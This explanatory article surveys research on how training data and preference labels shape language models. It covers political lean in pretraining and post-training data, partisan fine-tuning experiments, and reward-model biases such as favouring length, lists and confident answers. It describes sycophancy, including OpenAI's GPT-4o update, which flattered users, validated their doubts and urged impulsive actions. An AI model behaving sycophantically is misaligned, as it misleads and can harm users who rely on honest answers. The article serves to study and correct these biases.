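Labelling 100,000 documents took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so the researchers worked with samples. For OLMo 2 they used reservoir sampling, which draws a uniform random sample of $N$ documents in a single pass through the corpus. The first $N$ documents enter the sample. After that, document number $i$ enters with probability $N/i$ and replaces a randomly chosen document in the sample. With a sample of 200,000, for example, the millionth document has a 20% chance of entering. The researchers excluded code and non-English text.

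In the revised version, two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covered everything from recipes to political articles without a clear lean. When the models disagreed, a left or right label overrode a neutral one, and Gemma's label took precedence if one model chose left and the other right.

Olmo 3's post-training data has a smaller share of politically leaning documents than the pretraining corpora, but more of those documents lean left. On average, 5.4% of documents in the pretraining corpora leaned left or right, compared with 2.46% in the post-training data. For every right-leaning document, there were 1.66 to 2.55 left-leaning ones in the pretraining corpora, 4.47 in the preference data and 6.29 in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. The counts for OLMo 2, from the first version, follow the same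 pattern.

| OLMo 2 training data | Documents | Left | Right | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 299,915 | 4.3% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Midtraining | 200,000 | 5.3% | 1.7% | 3.1 |
| SFT | 193,447 | 1.5% | 0.13% | 11.8 |
| Preference (DPO) | 313,609 | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

The SFT ratio is almost twice as high in the first version as in the revision. Both the data and the classifier changed between versions (the first used Llama 3.3 70B), so it is unclear which caused the drop.

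The classifiers' errors also make the exact ratios uncertain. Ceron and colleagues tested the classifiers on 2,923 human-labelled American news articles. Qwen correctly identified 51% of the left-leaning articles and 73% of the right-leaning ones, while Gemma identified 50% and 68%. If Qwen missed documents at the same rates in a corpus, and made no other errors, a measured left-to-right ratio of 1.66 would correspond to a true ratio of about 2.4.

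False alarms, where the model labels a neutral document as left or right, could also distort the ratio. Qwen gave such a label to about 10% of the neutral news articles. At that rate, false alarms alone would exceed the 5.4% of pretraining documents that were labelled left or right. The false-alarm rate on pretraining documents must be much lower, since most web pages have nothing to do with politics, but a test on news articles cannot show how many of the labelled pages are actually partisan.

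The researchers also counted documents from 94 news outlets with a known lean, a check that did not depend on the classifiers' left-right labels. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents, depending on the corpus. However, 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning, so this count adds little support.

### Comparing documents and answers on eight issues

Ceron and colleagues compared the data with the models' behaviour on eight policy issues. A language model labelled whether documents supported or opposed each one. Support for an expanded welfare state, environmental protection, an open foreign policy or a liberal society counts as left-wing. Support for free-market economics, restrictive public finances, restrictive migration policy, or law and order counts as right-wing.

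The models then responded to 239 policy statements, with 2,160 answers collected for each. The statements came from seven European countries' voting advice applications, online questionnaires that match voters with parties. Models generally supported the four left-wing aims and opposed the right-wing ones, although their stance on law and order was weak. Pythia, however, tended slightly to support restrictive migration policy.

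For each pair of model and dataset, the researchers computed the Pearson correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{8} (x_k - \bar{x})(y_k - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k - \bar{x})^2 \sum_k (y_k - \bar{y})^2}},$$

where $x_k$ is the stance of the documents on issue $k$ and $y_k$ is the stance of the model. The average over seven pairs was 0.88.

| Model | Data | $r$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Pretraining | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
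| Olmo 3 base | Midtraining | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | SFT | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | Preference | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Preference | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

Five of the seven pairs involve Olmo 3, so the average mostly describes one model family. Pythia's correlation was not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers.

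### Why the correlation is weak evidence about causes

With only eight issues, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and even high correlations have wide confidence intervals. Falcon 2's interval, for instance, runs from a moderate correlation to a nearly perfect one.

A bigger problem is that the eight issues are not independent tests. If a corpus and a model both lean left, their scores will be high on the four left-wing aims and low on the four right-wing ones, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Based on the published counts of supporting and opposing documents, a hypothetical model that took the left-wing side equally strongly on every issue would have stances that correlate at 0.91 with those in RefinedWeb and 0.90 with those in the Pile. Both figures are higher than the correlations for the real models trained on those corpora. The results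 therefore show that the data and the models share a general lean, but give little evidence that models follow their data issue by issue.

Many open models share much of their training data, so a match between answers and training data found only among them might come from a single unusual dataset. Using three largely separate corpora rules out that explanation. However, the stances in the four pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another across the eight issues, so a model that matches its own corpus will match the others almost as well. This similarity may help explain why models from different developers give similar political answers, but it makes it very hard to tell whether a model's answers reflect its own corpus in particular.

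The political stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, yet the models trained on them score 0.88 and 0.66. The stances in the data are very unlikely to explain that gap.

Correlation is also unaffected by scale. If each of a model's stances were twice as strong as the corresponding stance in its data, $r$ would still be 1, so the study cannot show whether training amplified the lean.

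The classifiers might have the same political lean they are supposed to measure. A classifier that places the centre further left than the human annotators do would label mildly left-leaning articles neutral. Both classifiers did miss more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, though a left-leaning bias is only one possible reason for this gap in recall. It would make the corpora look less left-leaning than they are, so it could not explain the imbalance towards the left.

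The correlation also does not show which documents influenced the models' stances. Ceron and colleagues assume that partisan documents have more influence than neutral ones, despite being far rarer. They found that Olmo 3's base model already had the same pattern of stances as its later versions, which they take as a sign that the lean is established during pretraining. However, the assistant-like text in Olmo 3's midtraining data may also have contributed.

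The SFT data contained significantly stronger stances than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight issues. Some of this difference may come from the style of assistants' answers. One frequent topic in Olmo 3's post-training data has keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive" and "respect", and an answer that declines to stereotype people could count as support for a liberal society without favouring any party. The researchers say their correlations do not show causation.

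### Experiments with partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether training data causes political leanings by continuing the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on different political text. They built six corpora of similar size, one each for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and from Reddit, and removed potentially hateful posts. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements that produces a social score and an economic score from −10 (liberal or left) to +10 (conservative or right). RoBERTa filled in a missing verb such as "agree" or "disagree", while GPT-2 wrote a reply that a separate model classified.

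The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest reported change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most changes were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while news text changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. Training for longer or on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

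Feng and colleagues also trained four of the partisan RoBERTa models to detect hate speech and misinformation. The two trained on left-leaning text scored 89.8 and 89.9 on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0 and 88.8 for the two trained on right-leaning text. The researchers report that right-leaning models tended to do better on hate speech against white people and men. But for men, the model trained on right-leaning news scored highest of the four (86.9) and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored lowest (83.7).

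Scores on the Political Compass Test can also change after training on text that has nothing to do with politics. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on eight datasets, half of them political and half neutral. Counting the test's two scores separately, they made 32 comparisons with the original models for each kind of data. The score changed significantly in 26 of the 32 comparisons for neutral data and 24 of the 32 for political data. A changed score is therefore poor evidence that a model has absorbed a political view. Feng and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss, because left- and right-leaning text generally moved the models in opposite directions, but the smaller shifts they found could be side effects of further training.

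Newer experiments use longer answers and better comparisons. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced answers. The answers were factually defensible, written in dry academic prose, and did not mention parties or politicians. The right-leaning set moved the model's answers to the right on most other topics, including criminal justice, and the left-leaning set moved them to the left. Putting five of the training examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, had a weaker effect in the same direction.

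Training on right-leaning answers unexpectedly made the model's answers more extreme on questions designed to elicit hard-left views. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original model scored 0.11 for extremity, the model trained on left-leaning answers scored 0.37, and the one trained on right-leaning answers scored 0.31. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model more likely to give extreme answers in general, as well as changing its political lean.

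These results make post-training data a plausible source of political lean even when few of its documents are political. But political content was more concentrated in the 200 answers than in Olmo 3's post-training data, where only about 2.5% of documents lean either way. The effect persisted when Graham and colleagues mixed in generic data, which makes the experiment somewhat more relevant to ordinary training.

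*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) reports the most informative test of pretraining data. The researchers continued pretraining separate copies of Llama 2 13B, each on one of three sets of Chinese-language documents: news articles scripted by the Chinese government, other state-controlled news with the same mix of topics and dates, or a random sample of web pages with both kinds of news removed. Each model then had the same kind of English-language post-training. The second set serves as a control that separates the effect of the government's scripts from the effect of training on Chinese news about the same events.

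All three sets made answers about China's government more favourable, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave more favourable answers than the original to questions in Chinese in nearly 80% of comparisons. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it described China as a democratic country.

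The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. Llama 2 was also trained on relatively little Chinese text, so a few thousand documents may have influenced it more than they would a model trained on more. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 but say they cannot know how closely their experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

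State-coordinated text is common enough in real training data for the effect to matter. Waight and colleagues found long passages shared with state-coordinated media in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. In a blind comparison of GPT-3.5's answers, nine annotators judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. The gap could have other causes, such as more favourable views among ordinary Chinese writers, but the retraining experiment shows that state media can produce one.

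### What counts as political bias

Ceron and colleagues described the models' "political biases" in the first version of their paper, but mostly use the word "stances" in the revision. A stance is the side a model takes, which can be described without the outside reference point that a claim of bias requires, and the researchers do not offer such a reference point. They argue that true political neutrality is impossible, since giving every opinion equal room would include apologies for Nazism. They ask developers to document the political content of training data but do not argue for balancing it.

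Kamal and colleagues note that political questions often have no single correct answer, and that researchers have measured bias by a model's place on a left-right scale, its agreement with particular parties or its skew on individual issues. The choice of measure can change whether a model is judged biased. In RefinedWeb, 79% of the documents that take a side on environmental protection support it. Suppose a model trained on this corpus supports it in 80% of its answers, and 60% of voters in some country support it. The model leans towards support by 30 percentage points relative to an even split, 20 relative to those voters and 1 relative to its training data.

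In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) compared models' views on 32 US Supreme Court cases, on topics such as abortion and voting rights, with the views in their training data and with public opinion in surveys. The models' views strongly reflected those in their training data but did not correlate strongly with public opinion. A developer who wanted a model to represent the public would consider it biased, even if it had accurately learned the views in its training data.

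Political bias can also be measured against votes in parliament. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) compares the votes a model predicts with those that politicians cast. This ties the measurement to real decisions, but politicians' votes also reflect party discipline and coalition deals, so they can differ from what the public wants.

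Each of these reference points also depends on the country. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, compared models' answers on American and Chinese issues and concluded that researchers need to measure political bias separately for each language and context. Ceron and colleagues mix two contexts. Their instructions to the classifiers define left and right by the views of American Democrats and Republicans, but the statements they put to the models come from European elections. A position that counts as left-wing in the United States, such as support for public healthcare, can be shared by the main parties in Europe.

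## What preference labels reward besides quality

Few preference labels concern politics, but they all record a rater's taste. A rater who picks one of two answers usually gives no reason, so the label is the same whether the rater chose the answer because it was correct, longer or flattering to the user. Developers then train a model to predict these choices and treat its predictions as a measure of quality.

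### How a choice becomes a reward

The formula introduced earlier for turning choices into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In compact form, it is $P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$, with $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. Training lowers the average of $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all labelled pairs. This loss falls when the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's, whatever the rater's reason for choosing it.

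Any feature that helps predict raters' choices can therefore add to the reward by itself. For example, if raters compare equally good answers and choose a bulleted list over plain prose a fraction $s$ of the time, the loss is lowest when being a list adds $\ln \frac{s}{1-s}$ to the score. When $s$ is 0.6, this bonus is about 0.41.

A reward model can learn to favour lists even if raters don't. Suppose two models wrote the answers, and the better one also used more lists. Raters would then choose answers with lists more often because their content was better. But a list is much easier to detect than a factual error, so the reward model may learn to score answers by their format. This would predict the training labels well, but it would fail once a language model learned to put poor content into lists.

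### Five features, one at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measures such shortcuts using pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (here, excessive agreement with the user) or vagueness. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the jargon version mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis", and the sycophantic version praises the user's "insightful question".

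GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add more of the feature, then rewrote that version to take the feature back out. The researchers compared the two rewrites, not the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority. They also scored the pairs with four reward models and asked three general-purpose models to pick the better answer.

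The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for the human raters. They preferred the answer with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for the raters. The reward models chose vague answers about 61% of the time, and their choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the vagueness pairs. Their strongest preference was for lists, at 89.5%, but the human raters chose lists about as often.

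These results depend on the baseline. Compared with an even split, the reward models had a very large bias towards lists and almost none about jargon. Compared with human raters, they had a very large bias about jargon and almost none towards lists.

The reward models chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did. People chose them in about half of pairs, while the general-purpose models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in roughly 75% to 85%. Developers who replace human annotators with such models could therefore introduce a preference for sycophantic answers that human raters do not have.

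The human judgements used as the reference are unreliable for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people choosing by coin toss would average 75% on this measure. The raters scored 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, although they could also declare a tie, which lowers these figures somewhat. With so little agreement, a reward model that contradicts the majority on a particular pair is not clearly wrong. The average rates are more dependable, and a gap of 26 points on length is too large to be noise. Agreement on vagueness was much higher (85.7%), but the raters were three of the paper's authors, who knew what the study was testing.

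### How much the training labels explain

All four reward models were trained on the Skywork collection, which combines several preference datasets. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured as a list, it was labelled the better answer 65.5% of the time. The figure was 54.4% when only one answer contained jargon.

If the answers differed in nothing else, these shares correspond under the Bradley–Terry formula to score bonuses of 0.64 for a list and 0.18 for jargon. With a bonus of 0.64, the list wins every pair that would otherwise tie. A reward model can therefore pick the list nearly every time even when the labels favoured it much less often, which may be why the list's share rose from 65.5% in the labels to 89.5% in the test.

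The reward models did not show the same amplification for jargon. They chose it in 47.5% of the test pairs, less often than it was preferred in the training labels. They look biased compared with the human raters mainly because those raters disliked jargon far more than one would expect from the labels. The researchers think people may have noticed the jargon more when it was the main difference between two answers.

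The labels explain the reward models' preference for length least well. Across the training pairs, length had about the same correlation with the label as with human choices in the experiment, where people tended to prefer shorter answers and the reward models longer ones. Averaged over the five features, the correlation with the preferred answer was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models exaggerate slight patterns in their data, which explains the preference for lists better than the preference for length.

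They then tried to remove the biases by adding training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and left the preference label unchanged. They trained each reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes mixed with ordinary examples. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

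| Feature | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

On average, the reward models' disagreement with human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' and people's preference rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Nearly all of the clear improvement came from penalising vagueness and jargon. The models had no excess preference for lists or sycophancy to remove, so penalising those features either had no effect or moved the models away from the raters.

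The retraining shows that a fairly small number of labels can change what a reward model favours, but not that the original labels caused its original preferences. The researchers did not train a language model on the corrected rewards, so the effect on actual answers is unknown.

### Biases that survive in stronger reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and many now select their data to avoid it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 ranking. They gave each model a wrong solution to a school maths problem and a correct one, which was either concise (about 170 words) or padded (about 480).

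An older reward model, built on DeBERTa, chose the correct solution more often when that solution was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had used data curated to remove the preference for length, which seems to have overcorrected for it.

The other tests found these biases:

- **Confidence.** When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer with a hedge.
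- **Position.** Moving the correct answer to a different place among the options changed the results by 2% to 28%.
- **Agreement.** The researchers kept only questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.
- **Style.** Rewards correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in one direction or the other.

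Fein and colleagues tried to correct these biases without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over answers with a feature, did the same for answers without it, and took the difference as a direction $p$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from the activation $h$ for each new answer:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\, p.$$

The corrections reduced the biases related to length and confidence, and reduced position bias in most of the models. With all the corrections applied together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Sycophancy was harder to correct. Whenever the correction made a reward model less likely to agree with a mistaken user, it also made the model less likely to agree with a user who was right, or had some other drawback. The researchers concluded that agreement shares a direction with useful information. They also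 expect style bias to be hard to correct this simply, because style is closely tied to content.

Other teams have changed smaller parts of the model. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) suppressed internal features linked to presentation and raised accuracy on the hard part of a reward-model test by an average of 7.3 points. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) replaces the activations of bias-related neurons with their median values and reports that language models trained with DPO on the corrected preferences were more truthful.

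Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter but also overconfident, and its accuracy dropped on open-ended factual questions but not on multiple-choice ones. They repeated the training with four random seeds at each of three penalty strengths, including zero. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty caused the shift.

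The likely explanation is that short answers and confident answers both scored well for reasons partly unrelated to quality. Once longer answers were penalised, the easiest remaining way to raise the score was to sound sure. A test on a fixed set of answers cannot detect this, because the new behaviour appears only in answers the language model writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can give identical results whether a correction removed a bias, shifted it to another trait or overcorrected. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart.

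### A bonus for familiar text

Raters may also reward answers simply for being familiar. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias and argue that it helps explain why assistants give such similar answers to open requests. For example, an assistant asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time.

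Their argument is short enough to give in full. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ under the reference model, the model at the start of preference training. A familiar answer has a high $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If raters add a bonus for familiarity, with weight $\alpha$, the reward is

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

In the earlier formula for the end point of preference training, $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, with $\beta$ again the strength of the penalty, this bonus becomes a power, because $e^{(\alpha/\beta) \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}}$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$:

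$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so their relative probabilities depend only on the power of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\alpha = \beta$, the exponent is 2. Two equally good jokes that the reference model produces 60% and 40% of the time then have weights of 0.36 and 0.16, and the split becomes about 69 to 31. With an exponent of 5, it would be about 88 to 12, even though no rater thought the more common joke was funnier.

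*Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ using HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper forms 6,874 pairs of answers that share a prompt and a correctness rating, then tests whether the answer that is more probable under a base model also got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in familiarity multiplied the odds of the higher rating by 1.42 to 1.47.

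This is good evidence that raters favour familiar text among equally correct answers, but weaker evidence of a bias, since the more probable answer may also be clearer or better organised. In four other preference datasets, base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, but those pairs were not matched for correctness, and the labels in one dataset came from GPT-4.

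The size of the effect is also less certain than the derivation suggests. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 estimated from per-token averages is equivalent to 0.0057 in the formula. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent would be 1.057, and a 60/40 split would become only 60.6/39.4. For answers of ten tokens, the exponent would be 1.57 and the split about 65/35. Typicality bias could therefore matter a good deal for short answers such as jokes and names, but have little effect on the balance between two long answers.

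Zhang and colleagues propose a way to get more varied answers without further training. The user asks for several answers and their probabilities, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. Assistants can therefore still produce varied answers, but the result does not show whether raters' taste made their usual answers less varied.

Other stages of training can reduce variety too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a comparison in which some model families lost most of their diversity in supervised fine-tuning and others in DPO. In the paper's experiments, three of four tuned models repeated the same survey answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as human respondents did. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought all four close to the human level. On programming tasks, some models started out more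 varied than people. Narrow output is therefore not an inherent limit of language models, but these experiments used no preference labels, so they do not test the argument about raters.

A model that judges other models' answers could in principle pass on its own preference for predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made a model's writing more predictable but hardly changed its preference for predictable writing when it acted as a judge.

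### When agreement pays

A liking for agreement among raters has more serious consequences than a liking for lists, because the user may be wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. Let $p$ be the share of agreeing answers before training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers, $m_0$ the average over answers that correct the user, and $Z$ the average over all answers. The change in the share of agreeing answers is

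$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

If the model almost never agrees with a false belief before training, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and there is little to amplify. Otherwise, whether agreement becomes more or less common depends on $m_1 - m_0$. Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh a lower average, so a reward model that favours corrections on average can still make the model more sycophantic if training optimises strongly enough, which corresponds to a small $\beta$. For example, suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing answers average 0.3. If the model agrees half the time before training, training with $\beta = 2$ lowers that to 45%, but $\beta = 1$ raises it to 52% and $\beta = 0.5$ raises it to 85%.

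Shapira and colleagues also show how labels that favour agreement can produce such a reward gap. These gaps were common in their computational experiments, and their direction predicted whether sycophancy rose or fell.

The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

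The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

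Changing the weights given to the two signals could cause this even if the signals themselves stayed the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.5 higher than an agreeing answer, and user feedback scores the agreeing answer 0.8 higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the correction's weighted score is 0.24 higher. With equal weights, the agreeing answer's is 0.15 higher. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

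Before launch, the standard evaluations showed no cause for alarm, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style. The hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company launched the model because of the positive user signals and later described this as the wrong call.

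The user trial was poorly suited to finding this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that had learned to win users' approval would do well on those ratings.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

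OpenAI's account establishes what the model did and when, but its explanation of why is the company's own judgement. OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs data. The explanation fits the theory well, but the same update also included changes to memory and data, and OpenAI thinks each may have contributed.

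### A hypothesis about raters under strain

Paid raters' feelings, like those of ordinary users, might affect their labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesises that raters who work under sustained stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The paper includes a plan for testing this but has no direct evidence from preference raters. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who see a great deal of violent and abusive material.

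They calculate that even a modest effect could matter. If 20% of labels came from raters under strain, and strain raised the chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points, the overall chance would rise by 3 points. Labels that would have split 50/50 between two answers would split 53/47, adding about 0.12 to the validating answer's relative reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, that would multiply its odds in the trained model by about 3.3 and turn an even split into 77 to 23. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not help, because the extra raters would be biased in the same way.

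One of their predictions is that affected models would be unusually validating when users write about distress or loneliness, but not when they ask neutral questions. Outsiders could check this, but a positive result would not establish the cause, because a company might have designed its model to be warm with distressed users. A more direct test would be to check whether raters' preferences shift as they see more disturbing material, but only the companies and their contractors hold the records needed for this.

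### Declaring what counts as bias

If raters' tastes distort the labels, one remedy is to estimate the distortion and keep it out of the language model. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, do this with a change to DPO. A developer first declares an attribute, such as length or the use of a woman's name. Each annotator $k$ then gets a bias $\theta_k$ towards it:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A + \theta_k \delta_A - r_B - \theta_k \delta_B\big),$$

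where $\delta$ is 1 for an answer with the attribute and 0 for one without. Training fits the biases and the language model together. When an annotator's bias already explains a choice, the language model learns less from it, and when an annotator chooses against that bias, the model learns more.

To test the method, the researchers planted biases of known size. They ended each answer with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour women's names and names more common among Black Americans. Before preference training, the models signed with each group of names about equally often. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of a woman's name from about 0.5 to 0.96, and that of a name more common among Black Americans to 0.99. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of these shifts in two models, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. Although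 the annotators were simulated, the planted bias entered only through the labels, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that biased labels cause biased outputs than a correlation between the two would be.

The results with real annotators were more mixed. The researchers used MultiPref, a set of 30,847 judgements by 227 people, who chose longer answers about 73% of the time and answers with Markdown formatting about as often. Despite these similar preferences, DPO had very different effects on length and formatting. The smaller model's answers became 96 tokens longer, but its use of Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs. BA-DPO removed about half of the added length, which may be roughly the right amount, since longer answers are sometimes better.

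Ferrara and colleagues prove that labels can show how annotators differ from one another, but not how much of their shared preference is bias and how much reflects real quality. This is the main limitation, and it follows from the formula, because adding 1 to the reward of every answer with the attribute and subtracting 1 from every annotator's bias leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute as common as it was before preference training, so any bias the model already had remains. A developer can instead set a target, such as equal use of men's and women's names, but length has no obvious target.

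The method also corrects only for declared attributes. When the researchers declared one of the two planted biases, BA-DPO removed only part of it, and the other stayed in the model. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose likewise targets a single behaviour already identified, sycophancy. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared level of bias from a small set of judgements by annotators known to be unbiased, but developers would have to decide who those annotators are.

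## Reward models that learn from the same labels and still differ

Developers usually build a reward model from a finished language model. They replace the part that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs a single score, then train the result on preference labels. The reward model's scores can therefore reflect the language model underneath as well as the labels. To separate the two influences, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 with others built on Google's Gemma 2. Even with identical labels, the Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words such as "freedom", and the Gemma-based ones to words such as "love".

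### Scoring every one-word answer

The method, exhaustive token search, comes from an earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama 3. The search involves no sampling, so decoding settings can't affect the result. Reward models use different scales, so the researchers compared the ranks of words instead of their scores.

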